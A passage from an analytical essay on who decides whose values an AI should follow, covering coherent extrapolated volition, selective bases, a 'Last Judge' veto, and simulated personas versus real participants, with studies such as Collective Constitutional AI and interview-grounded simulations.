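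Such a rule can favor some people even when the AI knows exactly what each person wants. Suppose there are ten possible futures. Rui likes five of them, including the tenth, and dislikes the other five equally. Sara hates the tenth and doesn't mind which of the others she gets. With the variance set to 1, Rui's scores are 1 and −1, a gap of 2 points, while Sara's score for the tenth future is 3.3 points below her score for the rest. If the choice is between the tenth future and one Rui dislikes, Sara gets her way. If the designers had instead given everyone the same range from best to worst, Rui and Sara would tie.

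Perfect simulation may also be impossible. Yudkowsky says that quantum events make people's futures partly unpredictable however much computing power is available, so a good extrapolator would give ranges. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. If the AI could act only with at least 80% agreement, that forecast wouldn't settle whether it could act. The designers, or the procedure they started, would have to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

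A perfect model would also show that many people want to take part, not just get the right result. Yudkowsky would like to know that his own choices played a role in the extrapolation, because this would give a sense of participation, but he guesses that CEV could work without it. Habermas, who argues for real discussion, treats participation as much more important.

Designers could give simulated people some power without adding them to the base. Cederborg's rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which gives people a say over preferences that concern them, was meant for people whose volitions the AI already extrapolates. If designers applied it to outsiders too, a simulated porter could block some of the wishes that people in the base have about him. This would protect the real porter if the model of him were perfect, but a poorly simulated porter might approve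 of things the real one would hate. The designers would also have to choose the rule and make sure later revisions didn't remove it.

### The case for a selective base

Some people think a small base would be better than a broad one even if outsiders had no guaranteed influence. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (Phlebas, 2011), posted on the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, proposed extrapolating a small group of distinguished people. Phlebas suggested Nobel laureates, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, and thought too few people would support a base made up of the AI's programmers.

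Part of the case for using laureates is practical. The AI may be ready before anyone can scan billions of brains, and some people will refuse to be scanned. Laureates are also fairly similar, so their wishes should conflict less and the AI should identify agreement more easily. The programmers could study a small number of minds closely and run trials.

Phlebas also thinks a selective base would protect against bad programming. The first version of the extrapolation won't be ideal, even if an ideal one might bring everyone to the same good values. If it handles most people's minds badly, the AI's attempts to revise it could settle into a "lousy equilibrium". Starting with people who already have good values would leave less for the extrapolation to do, and the base could still expand later.

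Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation already provides, and saw no reason to think great scientists are especially moral. Another warned that a group of similar people with unusually large egos could go seriously wrong, and suggested a lottery to solve most of the practical problems.

A lottery is a good answer to much of the case because it keeps the base small without requiring the designers to judge who is wise. If they drew 10,000 people at random from the whole world, a group that makes up one in a thousand people would almost certainly have members in the base. Very small groups would usually have no members in it. An uncontacted tribe of 200 people would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance. Phlebas replied that such tribes couldn't take part anyway and suggested drawing from people who applied. Drawing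 only from applicants would exclude people who had never heard of the project or didn't trust it. A lottery also wouldn't provide the similar minds or refined values that Phlebas wanted.

Another commenter argued that if extrapolating a sample is the most practical way to estimate what humanity wants, a competent AI can work that out for itself. An AI could study 10,000 people to estimate what everyone wants, as a pollster does, and still aim to satisfy everyone. Phlebas would instead make the laureates' own volitions the goal.

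One commenter asked why the AI's creators would extrapolate anyone but themselves, except for political reasons, since extrapolating themselves would by definition give the best result for them. Phlebas answered that fallible programmers might extrapolate their own group less well than another. Phlebas also argued that a programmer should prefer extrapolating 1,000 kind strangers to extrapolating himself and 999 psychopaths. The first answer applies to any team that trusts its own values more than its code, but the second shows only that extrapolating other people can be better than extrapolating a bad group that includes you.

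The most general objection is that other projects could use the same reasoning. A commenter compared extrapolating your favorite group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled, sincere and afraid of making a mistake. Most outsiders would advise them to extrapolate all of humanity rather than religious leaders of their own choosing. The programmers would give the same advice to an atheist building an AI, since they couldn't expect an atheist to extrapolate only Muslims.

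Phlebas rejects this reasoning and is content to judge that laureates are a better choice than humanity as a whole and that al-Qaeda's favorites are a worse one. That judgment may well be right, but every team that prefers its own group will also think its choice is better. A commenter also pointed out that the programmers are ignorant about parts of their own morality.

### Everyone alive, with a check by the contributors

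Arbital argues that rival groups might agree in advance to extrapolate everyone alive, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both trust the experimental method. Alice would struggle to convince Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, but all three might accept a procedure that extrapolates everyone. The living can later add animals or the dead if they decide on reflection that these should be included.

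A reader's comment on the entry questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are among the people best placed to start a fight over AI. The commenter suggests that a more natural way to keep the peace would be to give each person just enough influence to have no reason to fight. This is a fair objection to the political argument, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness, because a deal that satisfied investors and regulators could still ignore everyone who had no power to object.

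Arbital's yes-or-no vote for the project's contributors, a safeguard in case most people are selfish even on reflection, is part of a longer procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, removing any worry they have about the coming check so that it doesn't affect what they want.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. They vote on whether the first result is too horrible to allow, not on whether they would prefer the fallback.
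3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The third step excludes some people's volitions on grounds that those people can't easily dispute. Someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can't reasonably complain when others treat him the same way.

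This check gives designers far less control than a narrow base would, because it has only three possible outcomes. Yudkowsky measures such choices in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Choosing among three outcomes takes about 1.6 bits, while choosing which of 20 attributes will vary in a set of personas takes 20 bits, with more than a million possible selections. But bits measure only the number of options, and a vote that shuts down the AI could matter more than any choice of attributes.

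The check also relies on the same technique it is checking. If the AI extrapolates people badly, it will probably extrapolate the contributors badly too, and the extrapolated contributors may approve a result that the real ones would find appalling.

### The Last Judge

A living person wouldn't share the extrapolation's errors. Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. The programmers may use the judge as an off switch, but they must not steer the outcome. Arbital describes a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer and can't use details of the outcome to adjust the result in their favor.

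With any such check, a judge could reject a good future, and both sources discuss this risk. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they look at the result, they may be horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have judged the America of 2000. Many abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake.

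A judge could also approve a bad future. Someone who has never thought about lip-reading could look at a hospital full of gentle, efficient robots and see nothing wrong. A judge who did notice the problem could answer only yes or no, and couldn't tell the designers to ask deaf patients. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that having a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out which goal an AI should have. Cederborg writes that there is currently no reliable way to distinguish a good goal from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction.

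If the judge says no, the programmers may want to change the procedure and try again. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because programmers who keep trying versions until they like the result are choosing it themselves. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the first version to pass would probably be one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. With a narrow base, those flaws could include harm to people whose lives neither the designers nor the judge understood. The designers could choose a judge from outside their circle, but one person can know only a few kinds of life firsthand.

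## Does asking real people remove this power, and what else limits it?

To learn about lives unlike their own, designers can ask the people who live them, but whoever runs a survey still decides whom to contact, what to ask and which answers to offer. The organizers of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and recommend a decision, also pick the speakers and write the briefing papers.

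A hospital could get the answer it wanted from 3,000 real people, without using any personas, by asking whether it should "modernize night care or keep the current understaffed system." Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists loaded questions and limited answer choices among the ways to bias an AI that follows society's values. Honest researchers also limit answers, as Jang and colleagues did with a Korean survey on housing support. A third of the survey's respondents put building dedicated housing among their top two choices, but the researchers left that option out when they reduced the question to a choice between two other policies for their personas.

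Organizers who ask real people still have much of the same power over the agenda, but those people can resist it in ways that personas can't.

### What participants can do that personas can't

Suppose the hospital asks a night porter whether robots should replace the night nurses. He can reject the question and ask why the hospital has to choose between nurses and robots. He can add an option, such as hiring more porters. If the hospital describes him as worried about his job, he can say he is worried about the patients. He can also walk out, or complain to a newspaper months later that the hospital misreported what he said.

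A language model can imitate some of this. A porter persona may well reject the question if the prompt allows it. But the designer decides whether it does, and she can delete an objection she dislikes and run the simulation again. The real porter remembers what he said and might complain, so organizers who know this have a reason to treat him fairly from the start, much as the mayor of New Haven proposed only what he expected the commission to accept.

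The format determines how much of this power participants have. A survey respondent given two options can skip the question but can't add a third. A member of an assembly can suggest a missing option if the agenda leaves time for it. Complaining works only if participants find out how the organizers used their answers. None of this helps people the organizers never invited, although if an assembly is public, they may hear about it and protest.

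### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements of possible rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model.

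The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and math. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules. The organizers also made many decisions themselves.

| Choice | What the organizers decided |
|---|---|
| Who took part | They balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. |
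| How people expressed their views | They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. They required most people to vote 30 times before adding a statement. They removed or rewrote statements, leaving 275. |
| How the views were combined | They ranked statements by agreement across groups, kept enough to cover 95 distinct ideas and merged similar ones. |

Huang and colleagues made these decisions because participants in trials without the opening statements were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope, and trials without the screening question produced poor data. But people who have never heard of generative AI will also have to live with it, and there may have been many of them. Huang and colleagues cite a March 2023 survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

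The organizers removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because training rules can't give a model the means to report anything. But the person who wrote the statement may have wanted Anthropic to build a different product, and a list of training rules can't include that request.

The rule for combining votes also affected the result. Polis sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The organizers scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other. In effect, a statement needed a score of 0.723 to make the list.

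Suppose 86% of each group agrees with one statement, while 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with another. About 86% of all participants agree with each statement. But the first scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and makes the list, while the second scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67 and doesn't. The organizers chose this rule, which protects the smaller group from being outvoted, a reasonable aim. They also set the cutoff at 95 ideas to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, and acknowledge that there was no "true" number.

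The researchers also had to reword general statements as instructions for comparing two responses, which Anthropic calls "subjective mapping". But Anthropic published the code and the data from before and after processing. An outsider can apply a different cutoff or rule and see which principles change, and a participant can check whether a statement she wrote was kept. This makes the power to complain much more useful, though people who failed the screening question have no statements to check.

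### Participation as cover

Publishing the procedure may not reveal why the designers chose it. Each of Baum's three decisions, about standing, measurement and aggregation, has several defensible answers. A designer can count every living person or only those who meet some moral standard. She can use people's present values or extrapolated ones, and weight them equally or by strength of feeling. If each decision has three reasonable options, she can choose from 27 procedures. Baum points out that a designer could predict the result of each procedure, choose the one that gives her what she wants and defend it on principle. Her argument might be sound even though it wasn't her reason for choosing that procedure.

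Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. Even with a million participants, a company could set rules that made the result predictable, then say it was only following the public's wishes.

People outside the project can also manipulate the result. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, and another country, which invested in weapons instead, kills the first country's population. The AI then follows the attackers' values. Past violence has a similar effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the world's population if others had not committed genocide against them, so an AI that counts the living equally partly rewards the killers.

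A simulation could include the views of people removed by violence, but it would also make some kinds of manipulation easier. Baum warns that if AI systems ever get a vote, someone could create a majority by copying software. Personas don't have votes, but a designer who counts their answers can change the result just as easily by copying a few lines of text.

Baum thinks some manipulation is good, such as the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed whose values counted. But society's combined values can't provide a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, because manipulation helps determine those values. Baum suggests relying on laws, journalists and civil society to counter bad manipulation, or giving the AI a goal that doesn't depend on people's values, such as increasing happiness. A hybrid could pursue happiness but follow people's values where doing so would reduce happiness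 only slightly. Designers could bias these goals too, because they would have to define happiness and decide how to measure it.

### Simulations built from people's own accounts

Designers have less to invent if the people they simulate describe themselves. One large study tested this approach with 1,052 Americans and produced the scores of 83% and 86% mentioned earlier. Its latest version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

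An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following a script that other researchers had written. It asked about the person's life story and views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. Participants then completed surveys, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave the model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that closely resembled the interview.

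| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

These are plain percentages, while the scores from earlier versions, including the 85% that *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports, are relative to people's own consistency. On that scale, the best result in the table is about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%, so the ratio can overstate how well a simulation captures individual people.

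Still, the model imitated people better when it had their interviews and survey answers. With only demographics, its answers matched the person's own 61% of the time and matched those of a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%. The extra information also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, such as too little variety and attitudes too closely tied to ideology. It didn't help with the economic games, where no version predicted individuals' choices more closely than the sample average did.

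Interviews mainly limit designers' power over how people are described. Park and colleagues still chose whom to recruit and which questions to ask. They aimed for 10.6% of participants to have no high school diploma, but only 2.3% did. All the interviews were in English, and participants had to speak their answers, so a deaf person who signs could not have taken part. Designers can also still combine the simulated answers however they choose.

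Real participants, unlike invented personas, can withdraw their consent, and for 25 years the researchers will try to honor requests to delete their data. Several of the researchers now have a stake in companies that simulate people, though the study's design and data collection predate those companies. The consent terms allow only academic use of the data.

### Personas derived from records

Interviews are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each person $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. Designers could instead build personas from existing records, as Lee, Perelli and colleagues did with film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. They measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the distribution of real ones.

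For the General Social Survey, this share was 15.1% when the prompt gave one attribute, such as "You are male". It was 16.3% with personas from shopping histories and 16.9% with personas from film reviews, which was no better than giving the model no description. These personas did worse partly because a language model guessed each person's demographics and sometimes put people in the wrong group. Personas from one other survey improved from 18.4% to 15.9% when the researchers grouped people by their true demographics. The best personas came from people's answers to other questions in the same survey, and they beat the one-attribute prompt by about one or two points in each of three trials.

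Records can bring in people the designers would never have imagined, but only people who leave records. The designers also choose which records to use. Lee, Perelli and colleagues warn against using these simulations instead of consulting people, especially those who are hard to reach. They recommend that anyone who uses one report how accurately it assigns personas to groups and how many people each group contains.

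### Letting people correct their own simulation

The hospital could show the porter the simulation of him and let him change it. This would limit the designers' power over his description more directly than an interview does. But he would need to see the simulated answers as well as the description, because people can approve a description that still produces a stereotype. In the study by Park and colleagues, a paragraph that people wrote about themselves was no more useful for simulating them than their demographics. Simulations based on the paragraph agreed with a purely demographic simulation more often than with the person.

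If the porter's simulation is as accurate as the best one in the table, he will find about 27 mistakes in every 100 answers he checks. Some won't be clear mistakes, because people changed their own answers about 20% of the time after two weeks. If he checks every answer, the simulation saves him no time, because he has in effect answered every question himself. He could instead check a sample and explain what the simulation misunderstood, but he might exaggerate his views to gain influence, as voters sometimes do.

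Correction is least useful for extrapolated volition. The porter knows what he thinks about robots today, but if a simulation predicts that he would welcome them after ten years of reflection, he can't easily tell whether the prediction is wrong or based on something he hasn't yet understood.

### Publishing the choices in advance

Designers could publish their personas, prompts and combining rule before they run anything. Cummins recommends that researchers register the purpose of a simulation, the human data they will compare it with and their measure of success. A designer who published these details first couldn't run 20 versions and present her favorite as the only one, unless she had already tried them privately.

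Registration rarely covers everything. Park and colleagues registered their core analyses, but added the combination of interviews and surveys later, along with all the measures of distortion. They disclose this, so readers can take it into account. Sticking strictly to a plan can also preserve a mistake. If a designer registers 100 personas and then learns that deaf patients can't lip-read a robot, she should add some deaf patients, and she can do so openly by publishing the results with and without them.

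Cummins also recommends reporting the results of every plausible configuration. If support for the robots runs from 35% to 70% depending on the model and wording, readers can see that the simulation doesn't settle the question. This limits the designer's power over wording, and over the combination rule if she varies that too. But she still decides which configurations are plausible, and can make the range look narrow by including many that are nearly the same. If every configuration uses the same list of personas, they may all produce the same answer, one that ignores deaf patients.

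### Checking against fresh human answers

Comparing a simulation with new answers from real people can expose errors that designers would not guess. Qi and colleagues compared simulated votes with voters' reported choices in American presidential elections. Removing gender from the voters' profiles reduced the largest error for any gender group by 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Claude, removing education reduced the largest error for any education group by 64%. But removing race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. None of these changes made predictions of individual votes less accurate, so a designer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one profile over another.

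The answers must come from people whose data the designers didn't use to choose the configuration. Cummins's 85 participants were too few for this to work well, and small groups make it harder. In a random survey of 5,000 people, about 100 will belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population, so the margin of error for that group will be about 10 percentage points. The check also can't include a group that the survey doesn't record.

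If designers need real answers to check a simulation, they could often ask people the question they care about instead, as Cummins points out. A simulation saves effort only if success on the questions designers check carries over to the ones they don't, and Cummins found little sign that it does. Nobody can check a prediction of what people would want after ideal reflection against real answers, because no one has reflected ideally.

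### Outsiders who can add personas

Designers could let outside reviewers change the list of personas as well as criticize it. An organization of deaf people could add a patient who lip-reads, and the porters' union could rewrite the porter. This is one of the few safeguards that directly limit the designers' power over who is simulated. The Polis process suggests that inviting outsiders to contribute can bring in a lot of material, since the organizers wrote at most 21 of the 275 statements that remained after moderation. But it doesn't show how well reviewers would notice who is missing from a list of personas.

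The designers may still choose the reviewers, and an open invitation reaches only people who hear about it. Adding personas also gives a group little influence if the designers decide by counting answers. Suppose 60 of 100 personas support the robots, and reviewers add five personas of deaf patients, who all object. Support falls from 60% to 57%, and the plan still passes.

If reviewers could add as many personas as they liked, any reviewer could win the vote by adding 200 copies of the same one. The designers would have to set a limit, which would give them back some of their power. It would be easier to leave the list open if each added persona contributed an argument instead of a vote.

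### Using simulation only to find arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to produce arguments, which people would examine before making the decision themselves. It wouldn't matter whether one persona or 50 mentioned lip-reading, so the simulation could be useful even if it got public opinion badly wrong. A hospital manager could check the point by asking a deaf patient. The designers would no longer need to weight the personas or choose a voting rule for them.

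The designer's choices would still matter, because people can weigh only the arguments they see. If she asks how the hospital should introduce robots, her personas may never discuss whether it should use them at all. If she leaves out deaf patients, the debate may never mention lip-reading. The managers may assume a long list of arguments is complete.

She also has to decide what to do with a long transcript. Jang and colleagues propose visual displays that summarize the positions and reasons, let readers trace how each one developed, and compare debates held under different conditions. A summary has to group similar points. If it puts lip-reading and complaints that the robots speak too quietly under "communication problems", a manager may conclude that louder speakers will solve them all. Tracing each point back to the debate would help, but the manager has to choose to do it.

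A designer can steer readers even with an accurate list. Suppose the debate produces ten good arguments on each side, and she shows the managers eight in favor of the robots and two against. Every argument is sound and the managers are free to decide, but she has still influenced the result. Publishing all the arguments would limit this, although few people would read them all if there were hundreds.

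A process like Polis could start with simulated arguments. Real people could then vote on them and add any arguments the personas had missed. The designers would still choose the opening statements and moderate what participants added, but participants could correct some of the designers' omissions before anyone made a decision.

With a narrow base, though, the designers' extrapolated volition determines the final decision. Better arguments could change what the designers would want on reflection, but nobody else would get a vote. Letting the people affected decide would mean giving up the narrow base, at least for that decision.
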